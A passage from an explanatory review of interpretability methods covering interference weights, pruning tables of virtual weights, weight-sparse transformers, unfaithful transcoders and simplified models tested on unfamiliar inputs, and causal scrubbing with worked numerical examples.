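Removing a positive weight takes probability away from token j and shares it among the others. This lowers the loss whenever j is wrong and raises it whenever j is right, so most weights help in some places and hurt in others. Two invented weights show how the scores can disagree with size. The scores are averages over the positions where the source token is present:

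| Weight | Probability of target | How often target is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001% | never | 0.000045 | −0.0000095 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.105 | +0.09 |

The smaller weight is about 2,300 times as effective.

Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens of training text, but they measured helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure for weights that don't feed a logit directly, and its sign is hard to establish when the gains and losses nearly cancel.

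### What the largest weights point to

The training text includes a paper title in capital letters that contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN" in this word, the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. The correct-token term in the formula for helpfulness is therefore always zero, and this positive weight can only make the loss worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the rest of the model lowers the logit for "utions" so far that the weight's contribution hardly matters.

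Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top entries are also capitalised and could plausibly continue a word.

Even if "utions" is useless, training can't remove the weight on its own, because it isn't a separate parameter. Changing it means changing the vector for "IN" or the vector for "utions", each of which contributes to thousands of other connections. Turner and colleagues infer that the weight is a by-product of superposition, since there would be no reason for it to be large if each virtual weight could be trained directly.

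Weights that do have an effect can also mislead a reader. One transcoder feature becomes strongly active on newlines in blocks of repeated declarations, which are common in languages such as Java. Its largest positive input weights from the current token and position come from positions in the text. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative ones. Someone reading these weights would probably conclude that the feature detects position in the document.

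The position also reaches the feature through attention. As one of the two contributions rose, the other fell by almost exactly as much (slope −0.993). Their sum is roughly constant and supplies at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The signal that turns it on comes from earlier code tokens such as "public", which both newlines and other whitespace attend to. The negative weights then keep the feature mostly off for whitespace that isn't a newline. These weights and the newline weight were among the most effective inputs, so the score identified the right part of the mechanism. But finding the cancellation required comparing the two routes, because removing one weight at a time leaves the opposing contribution in place.

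The raw table works well for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights are to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". These connections are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. The raw table works less well for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, because its largest weights are to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

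### How much of the table can go

These examples are typical in that helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, the median weight is about a third as large as the largest, so size hardly distinguishes them. Their effectiveness varies far more, with a median about 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In the middle of the range, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six families the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The most effective weights are therefore a good place to start reading a network, but a moderately effective weight may be either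 helpful or harmful.

The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and tested the model on held-out text from the same collection. Loss is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. The trained model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability.

| Virtual weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
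|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness lost about 0.2% of the model's gain over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level. Most of the table is therefore unnecessary for predicting this kind of text, and effectiveness identifies that part well.

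Even with 85% of the virtual weights removed, the table has 17 times as many entries as the original model has parameters. Cutting the table to roughly 2.9 million entries, the original model's parameter count, seriously damaged the model's predictions.

A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Tens of percent had a statistically clear benefit, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the full table. But an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights would be enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would keep 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

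The same sample suggests that harmful weights do the model only modest harm. Their combined harm was about a thirteenth of the helpful weights' combined benefit. So interference is a bigger problem for reading the table than for the model's predictions.

Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units for the number of weights left over. Their table treats every token separately, but the model may work with groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech. One connection between two groups would replace thousands between individual tokens. This is plausible, but they haven't found such units. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves into simpler components, is another attempt to find such units.

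### Dependence on the training text

Both scores are averages over training text, so the cleaned table depends on that text as well as on the weights. It omits connections that did little on that text. The held-out text came from the same collection, so the test of the pruned model doesn't show what the omitted connections would do on text from other sources.

The invented weight of 3 had almost no effect because its target had a probability of 0.001%. If an unusual input switched off the competing signals and the target's probability rose to 20%, the weight would still be 3, but the same formula would give an effectiveness of 0.72 at that position, 16,000 times higher than before. The cleaned table would still have no entry for this weight.

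Averaging can also hide an effect that does occur in the training text. The cutoff for removing 85% of the weights was an effectiveness of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A weight that changed the output by 0.4 nats at only one position in the 537 million tokens, and had no effect elsewhere, would average about 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and be removed.

A similar question arises in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger, commercial language model from Anthropic. The company's researchers found that many of its virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. Whatever its size, such a connection has no effect on how the model processes those tokens, but this doesn't settle what it would do if both features became active.

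An attacker might deliberately produce such a combination. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* mentions the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a network fail. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because most features are inactive, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never contains. In the example with three features, the attacker would activate features 1 and 2 together, which had always appeared separately.

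*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet18, an image classifier, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. This is evidence that interference can matter on unusual inputs, but it doesn't show that the particular weights Turner and colleagues removed would matter, since nobody has tested their model with adversarial examples.

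Olah and colleagues think that research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, can probably ignore interference weights. These weights are essentially noise that training did not remove, so they are weak evidence of what the model learned to do. But the researchers aren't fully convinced, and they suggest that whether a whole model can be understood from its weights may depend on whether interference weights can be ignored. The case for ignoring them is much weaker when the goal is to predict how a model responds to a hostile or unfamiliar input, because noise in the weights still affects the output.

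### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can train a model to have few connections from the start, rather than removing them after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

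They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or dense, model with a similar loss on its training data. In the quotation mark circuit, one neuron detects the opening mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

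The circuit for closing nested lists let the researchers predict a failure. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head produces "]]" if the average is high enough. A long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists, closing them with a single bracket. But the researchers found the circuit by using examples of the task, and they doubted that anyone could have traced it from the weights alone.

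Setting more of a model's parameters to zero, with the total number held fixed, makes it worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models can be more capable and easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) largely reproduced the small circuits but found that the search for them can return one that works differently from the full model.

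In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights from the feed-forward layers rather than circuits. For each nonzero weight, they found the positions in a text where removing it changed the predictions most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those positions. For a rule to pass, putting the weight back only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and putting it back everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and work reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

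In the OpenAI model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model that Drori had trained on simple stories, 1.5% for a dense model with the same design, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on a broad range of text. Among the weights with the largest effects on the loss, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. Sparse training clearly makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes. The test covers only when a weight matters, so a rule can pass without explaining what the weight does in those cases.

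## Controlled experiments: simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers tested the pruned table of virtual weights only on text like the text used to produce it. Testing a simplified model on unfamiliar inputs requires knowing which inputs are unfamiliar, which is hard for a model trained on a large part of the internet. It is easier for small models, because the experimenter decides what to leave out of the training data. In some experiments, the experimenter also writes the original network by hand and so knows the right description in advance.

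### Simplified attention in a bracket model

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran the basic experiment in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, much like those Wen and colleagues used. The brackets came in 20 types, and no training string had more than 10 open at once.

Each layer had one attention head. The trained models resembled an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand. The first head spreads its attention over the whole string, which lets the model compute the nesting depth, the number of brackets open at each position. The second head uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, whose type determines the correct closing bracket.

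Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head. Its attention score is the product of two vectors, a query computed from the current token and a key computed from an earlier one. In these models each vector has 32 numbers. The researchers made three kinds of simplified copy:

- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers applied it to the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, kept the top few directions and deleted everything else.
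- Clustering sorts the same keys and queries into groups of similar vectors. The copy then replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention leaves the keys and queries alone but gives 100% of the attention to the token with the highest score. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on a sample of data.

The experiments compared the simplified copies with the original network on several sets of 20,000 strings. Each model had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

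| Test set | What is new in it | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the bracket types, as in "{()}" after training on "([])" | Perfect |
| Unseen structures | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
| Greater depth | Nesting beyond the training limit | About 75% |

The copy that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on seen structures. On unseen structures it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. The copy made by clustering also agreed with the original less often on unseen structures than on seen ones. The copy with one-hot attention matched the original well on both kinds of structure, but it was slightly more accurate than the original at greater depth.

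Long strings of brackets can be arranged in so many ways that almost any new one has a structure missing from the training set, so the "unseen structures" test is less unusual than its name suggests. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample in the same way as the training data, the results were nearly identical to those on the longer unseen structures. The unusual set was the one with seen structures, where no string was longer than 30 tokens. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have exposed the four-dimensional copy's failures. Only the set with greater depth clearly goes beyond the training data. On that set, even an eight-dimensional copy failed at depths of 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right.

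### Why a copy can do worse or better than the original

Singular value decomposition keeps whatever varies most, which may not be what the model's output depends on. Suppose each key consists of two numbers. The first is 3 at even depths and −3 at odd depths. The second is 0.5 or −0.5 and distinguishes one even depth from another. The first number accounts for 97% of the variance, so a one-dimensional copy keeps it and deletes the second.

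When the query is (3, 0.5), the right bracket, with the key (3, 0.5), scores 9.25, and a wrong one, with the key (3, −0.5), scores 8.75. The right bracket therefore gets 62% of the attention and the wrong one 38%. In the copy, both score 9 and get 50% each. The deletion does no harm if a string contains only one of the two brackets, so the copy's accuracy depends on how often the test strings contain both.

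The real models showed signs of this. One of the strongest directions in their keys and queries separated odd depths from even ones. On unseen structures, the simplified copies tended to attend to a position an even number of places off. At shallow depths the original models made similar mistakes, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low, so the copies predicted those errors reasonably well. Beyond depth 10, the copies' mistakes diverged from the originals'.

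Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the 1,000 strings contained no deep nesting, so the analysis may have deleted directions that the model uses only for deeper brackets. Adding deeper strings to the sample might fix that. The researchers compare this problem to one in neuroscience, where some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with simple bars and grids could never have revealed what those cells do. Second, the analysis can delete a feature that the model depends on because it varies too little in the sample, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

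One-hot attention errs in the other direction because it removes a weakness of the original. Suppose the right bracket has a score of 2 and ten others have scores of 0. The right bracket gets only 42% of the original's attention, and if enough of the others point to a different type, the model gives the wrong answer. The one-hot copy gives the right bracket 100%. In the experiment, the copy's advantage came mostly from deep strings where the original attended most to the right bracket but also to others.

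A researcher who relied on the four-dimensional copy would expect failures that don't occur. Relying on the one-hot copy is more dangerous, because the researcher would miss real failures. The one-hot copy has this flaw despite its good record on unseen structures, so a copy that passes one test on new inputs may still fail another.

### The same test on computer code

The bracket task is artificial and has a single right answer, so the researchers repeated the test on models that predict the next character of a computer program. These models had four layers with four heads each. The researchers trained them on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on more deeply nested Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

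This time the researchers reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same on characters the original had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. Java showed no visible gap for deeper nesting, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next.

The gap was small for spaces and for reserved words such as "return", which often follow from the nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. One head stood out for repeated names. When the researchers cut its keys and queries to 16 dimensions, agreement on the characters in those names dropped to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text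 and copies what came next. A simplified copy is apparently least reliable where the model has to pick out one exact earlier token.

### A transcoder that memorises

The experiments on brackets and code simplified a model by deleting information. A transcoder can go wrong in another way, by learning a mechanism that the original layer doesn't have. Olah demonstrated this in 2025 with a layer simple enough that the right answer is obvious. The layer returns the absolute value of each of its inputs:

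yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is 0.7, the first term gives 0.7 and the second gives 0. If xᵢ is −0.7, it's the other way round. Each output depends on only one input.

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer. In most training examples, each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder found almost exactly the right solution, with a separate feature for each ReLU term. He then made one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again. At about 5% of the training data, this was enough to produce a new kind of feature:

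y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are numbers set by training. The feature detects the repeated example, p, and outputs the whole answer for it, whereas the layer processes p like any other input. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three inputs also shifted so that they were inactive on p.

A simplified version shows the consequences. Let λ = 1 and b = 2, and let the ordinary feature for x₁ be ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with matching ones for x₂ and x₃. For the first three inputs, the results are:

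| Input | Correct output | Memorising feature adds | Ordinary features add | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | nothing | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | nothing | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | nothing | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The transcoder is exactly right on the repeated example but wrong on a nearby one. Lowering the third input should change only the third output, yet it changes all three of the transcoder's outputs.

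For a transcoder to memorise something that the layer did not, an example must repeat in the transcoder's training data, and the training must penalise active features. The correct solution uses three active features on the repeated example p, and the memorising solution uses only one. If p makes up 5% of the data, memorising saves an average of 0.1 active features per example. That reduces the penalty by 0.1 times its strength, but increases the error on neighbouring examples. This fits the results Olah got when he varied both the repetition and the penalty, and found that their product determined whether memorising features appeared.

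A transcoder has to match each layer's output, which limits how far it can stray from the network's computation, but Olah argues that it can still stray. He presented the note as preliminary and asked readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

### Training a transcoder to respond like the layer

The memorising feature gives the right output on p but responds incorrectly to a small change in the input. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) because the feature responds only to the sum of the inputs.

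A table called the Jacobian records such responses. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two Jacobians are:

| | Layer | Transcoder with the memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposes adding the difference between the two tables to the training penalty:

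‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

The full penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables' entries, which is 6 in the example. Computing whole tables for a large layer would take a lot of computation. Training can instead nudge the input in a random direction v and compare the two responses, J_layer·v and J_transcoder·v. Averaged over many random directions, the squared difference between the responses is proportional to the full penalty.

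Reordering or rescaling a layer's neurons changes the weights but not the Jacobian. For a given input, a ReLU layer's Jacobian sums the products of the active neurons' incoming and outgoing weights, so it depends on both the weights and which neurons are active.

In the toy model, the new penalty removed the memorising feature, but the ordinary features for the first three inputs were still slightly wrong.

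A transcoder could satisfy this penalty without learning the right mechanism. For example, the feature ReLU(x₁ − 0.999) has a slope of 1 when x₁ = 1, like the correct feature ReLU(x₁), but its activation is only 0.001. If the sparsity penalty is proportional to activation, this feature adds almost nothing to it. The transcoder could keep its memorising feature to produce the output and add features like this one to correct the slopes. Olah mentions a similar trick in research on adversarial examples, where models learn to manipulate their gradients. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features penalises these weakly active features more.

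A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's may not be desirable in a real model, because of superposition. When a feature spread over ten neurons is active, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to contain one large component for the feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten would copy the layer's interference as well as its mechanism. Olah recommends pushing the Jacobians closer together without expecting them to agree completely. Researchers would still have to decide which of the remaining differences are harmless.

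### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

The transcoder in the toy model replaced a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of the feed-forward network at that layer and every later layer. They chose this design because real models often pass the same signal through many layers, and a cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with an ordinary transcoder at each layer.

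The same freedom lets the transcoder skip steps that matter. Take a network with three inputs, each either 0 or 1, that returns 1 only if all three are 1. It works in two steps:

first layer: e = ReLU(x + y − 1)

second layer: output = ReLU(e + z − 1)

A faithful stand-in would have one feature for each step. But two features that both belong to the first layer can reproduce both layers on all eight possible inputs:

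A = ReLU(x + y − z − 1), which adds to e

B = ReLU(x + y + z − 2), which adds to e and also directly to the output

When all three inputs are 1, the faithful version has two active features and the shortcut has only B, so a penalty that counts active features is smaller for the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues use a slightly different penalty, which depends on each feature's activation multiplied by the length of all its output weights taken together as one vector. If B writes 1 to each of two layers, that length is √2, about 1.41. Two separate features would have a length of 1 each, for a total of 2. Training therefore favours the shortcut under this penalty too, even though the resulting diagram shows nothing happening in the second layer.

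Some researchers object to a skipped step only if it leads to wrong predictions, so they ask for inputs on which the two models give different outputs. On the input (0, 0, 2), for example, the network returns 1 because z alone is large enough to activate the second layer, but the shortcut returns 0. The two agree whenever all three inputs are between 0 and 1, including fractions, so a test on mildly unfamiliar inputs would not reveal the difference. Changing an internal signal reveals it much more easily. If all three inputs are 1 and a researcher sets e to zero, the network's output drops to 0, but the shortcut's output stays at 1.

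Ameisen and colleagues discuss a possible case in a real model, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark. With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder doesn't show this reinforcement. The researchers acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism. The argument about penalties shows that training can reward a shortcut, but not how many features in a real transcoder are shortcuts.

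### Checking a stand-in against the original

Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs in several ways. The simplest is to run the stand-in alone. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, the stand-in for an 18-layer language model had the same top choice for the next token as the original 50% of the time. That figure excludes the easiest tokens, which the original predicts with high confidence.

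In the graph for a single prompt, the correction terms appear as error nodes with no inputs, so a reader can see how much of the calculation the features leave unexplained. One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware and disguised the request with scrambled spelling and random capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse. The researchers note that this prompt is quite unlike typical text. This failure was visible in the graph, whereas the four-dimensional bracket copy gave no sign that it was wrong.

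The more demanding check is to change a feature inside the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicts, and the new digit matches 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph had the right general structure but didn't predict the exact answer.

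Across 20 prompts, the researchers compared the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 means identical rankings). They also disturbed the stand-in and the original in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer.

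These tests are easier to pass than they may sound. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features together and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect, and they held the attention patterns fixed. Under those conditions, a direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to appear, so the more informative result is whether the later effects follow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this kind of test is still valuable because the features come from the stand-in, but the researcher reads the effect from the original model's output. If the stand-in misrepresents the calculation, some of the effects it predicts should fail to appear.

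Many researchers still rely on matching outputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 feed-forward layers of an image generator with transcoders and tested the result on 512 prompts. It called the transcoders "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis" because the images looked much the same. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that its smallest language model lacked a certain kind of circuit. It ruled out a poor stand-in as the reason because the stand-in's top choice matched the model's on 98.7% of tokens. That figure can't rule it out, because the four-dimensional bracket copy also agreed almost perfectly with its original on one test set, and the shortcut through the three-input network agrees on every input in its data.

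Measures of closeness can also conflict. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with stand-ins built from the model's own neurons. It measured how well each type reproduced a layer's output and how well the whole model worked with that type in place. The transcoders' layer-by-layer errors fell between those of two neuron-based versions, but their final predictions were much further from the original model's than those of any neuron-based version.

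*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tested a stand-in by swapping some of its layers into the original model. If the stand-in's later layers merely correct the mistakes of its earlier ones, the mixed model should predict badly. The stand-in trained with the complete method passed this test. When the researchers left out one part of the training objective, the stand-in's activations still closely matched the original's, but the mixed models predicted much worse. Closely matching activations therefore didn't ensure that the layers were interchangeable.

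### Predicting behaviour without claiming a mechanism

All these checks are based on the assumption that a description must capture the mechanism before anyone can trust it on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asking whether a researcher could predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by looking inside it as it processes familiar ones, without claiming to know how the model works.

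They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well because every training string satisfied both or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The unfamiliar inputs were strings like "())(()", which has three brackets of each kind but breaks the nesting rule at the third character.

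All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, most fell into two groups, one for each rule. A small third group classified a string as valid if it began with an opening bracket. That rule misclassifies half of the invalid training strings, so these models weren't using it on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a mechanism with no detectable effect on familiar data determined what the models did on new data.

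To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at attention from the end of each familiar string. They searched for heads whose attention separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. These heads and other attention statistics also helped predict the behaviour of models the researchers had set aside.

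To test the obvious explanation, that these heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. There were two main types of head. The less common type always attended more to the positions that broke the rule. In models with this type, forcing equal attention lowered accuracy on unfamiliar strings (judged by the nesting rule), as the explanation predicts. The far more common type attended to whichever positions matched the status of the final bracket. In models where this type was active on unfamiliar strings, forcing equal attention raised accuracy. These heads were therefore reducing the models' accuracy, even though their presence was a sign that a model followed the nesting rule.

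The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation that seems harmless on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. On unfamiliar strings, a quarter of the heads of the second type switched to attending consistently to the positions that broke the rule.

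Li and colleagues found a similar sign in 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn that doesn't wait does move the dogs", a model that has learned the grammar should move "does" to the front, while one that has only learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "doesn't". Both rules fit the training sentences. Models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences tended to follow the grammatical rule in unfamiliar ones, but disabling that attention pattern left their behaviour essentially unchanged.

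These results show that a sign can predict what a model will do even if it doesn't help researchers work out how to change the model. The sign became convincing only because the researchers could compare hundreds of models and check the answers. They also knew in advance which two rules to look for. Someone studying a single commercial model has neither advantage, and Li and colleagues say that extending the approach to larger models will be difficult.

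### From toy models to large ones

Olah's toy model disproves the general claim that a sparse transcoder must have found the right mechanism if it reproduces a layer's outputs on the training data. Neither this example nor the bracket experiment shows how often such failures occur in large models.

The conditions that cause trouble in the toy models also exist in large ones. Transcoder training always rewards sparsity, and ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. But a language model may well have memorised those passages itself, in which case a memorising feature would be correct. To check this, a researcher would have to give the original model slightly altered versions of a passage and see whether its responses change as the feature predicts.

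Scale could make the problem better or worse. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training a transcoder on varied text and making it match every layer will limit unfaithfulness, but they can't guarantee this. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one head at a time, and warn that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps. A complete replacement model simplifies even more of the network. Their code experiment suggests that the risk will vary by task and be higher for exact copying than for text that local clues make easy to predict.

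A finding about one model also may not apply to the next. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single point in its training. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we usually don't know whether the same circuit exists in GPT-2 medium, or in a copy trained from a different random start. Among the 270 bracket models, those with the same design and the same accuracy on familiar data could follow different rules because of the random start alone.

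Biderman and colleagues want researchers to judge theories by whether they correctly predict results that nobody has seen yet. Researchers can test a stand-in for a large model this way even if they don't know the large model's true mechanism. They can choose a kind of input that wasn't used to build the stand-in, record what it predicts, and then run the original. Failures will be easier to find if researchers search for them deliberately, for example by paraphrasing prompts until the two models disagree.

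## Intervention experiments: swapping signals the description treats as equal

Besides paraphrasing a prompt, a researcher can test a description of how a network works by swapping internal signals that the description implies are interchangeable. For example, if a unit is described as recording only whether a number is at least 5, replacing its activation on an 8 with its activation on a 7 should not change the output. If the output changes, the description is wrong or incomplete.

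Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), turned this idea into a general procedure. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Shlegeris was one of them. A hypothesis, in their sense, has three parts: a diagram of the network's own calculation, a diagram of a simpler calculation, and a list of which part of the network carries out each simpler step. Causal scrubbing then works backwards from the output:

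1. Pick a random reference input and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the output. For each part that feeds into it and appears in the hypothesis, pick a random input on which the matching simpler step has the same value as on the reference.
3. Repeat this for the parts that feed into those, matching the newly chosen inputs instead of the reference, and continue back to the start of the network.
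4. For any part that the hypothesis leaves out, use its activation on a random input.
5. Run the network with these activations and compare the result with the reference's correct answer.

If the hypothesis is right, none of this should hurt performance. The average loss over many reference inputs is the scrubbed loss, and Chan and colleagues convert it into a score:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

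The baseline usually comes from pairing each of the network's outputs with the correct answer to a different input. The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and Chan and colleagues warn that it means little as a fraction. They use it to compare hypotheses.

These experiments use resampling rather than zero or mean ablation because they usually test the claim that a part carries no relevant information. Suppose a network has a backup that takes over whenever a certain part outputs zero. Zeroing that part would then make it look useless. Resampling replaces the part's output with its output on another input. This keeps the backup off and supplies the wrong information, so the network performs worse.

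### A worked example

Take an invented network that receives two whole numbers, x and y, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. It returns 1 if either number is at least 5:

A = 1 if x ≥ 5, otherwise 0

B = 1 if y ≥ 5, otherwise 0

output = 1 if A or B is 1, otherwise 0

The correct hypothesis is that A stands for "x is at least 5", B for "y is at least 5", and the output for "at least one of these is true". Let the reference be (7, 2), whose correct answer is 1. We choose another input for which at least one statement is true, say (3, 6). Its x is below 5, so we take A from another input with x below 5, such as (1, 9), and get A = 0. Its y is at least 5, so we take B from another input with y at least 5, such as (8, 5), and get B = 1. The output is then 1, which matches the correct answer for the reference. Every other permitted choice also gives the right answer.

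Now suppose the hypothesis is that only x matters. Let the reference be (2, 7), whose correct answer is again 1. Under this hypothesis the output stands for "x is at least 5", which is false here, so we choose another input where it is false, say (4, 1). We take A from an input with x below 5, such as (0, 3), and get 0. B isn't part of the hypothesis, so it can come from any input. If it comes from (6, 2), B is also 0 and the network returns 0 instead of the correct 1.

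The original network never makes a mistake. Shuffling the correct answers makes it wrong 37.5% of the time, which is the baseline. Averaged over all the permitted choices, the scores are:

| Hypothesis | Wrong answers after swapping | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A: x is at least 5; B: y is at least 5 | 0% | 100% |
| A: x is at least 6; B: y is at least 5 | 8.3% | 78% |
| A: x is at least 5; B doesn't matter | 25% | 33% |

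A hypothesis that ignores half of the network still recovers a third of the loss. The hypothesis with the wrong threshold misdescribes A only when x is 5. A researcher couldn't tell from a score of 78% alone whether the error was in the threshold or somewhere else.

### Scores for a bracket classifier

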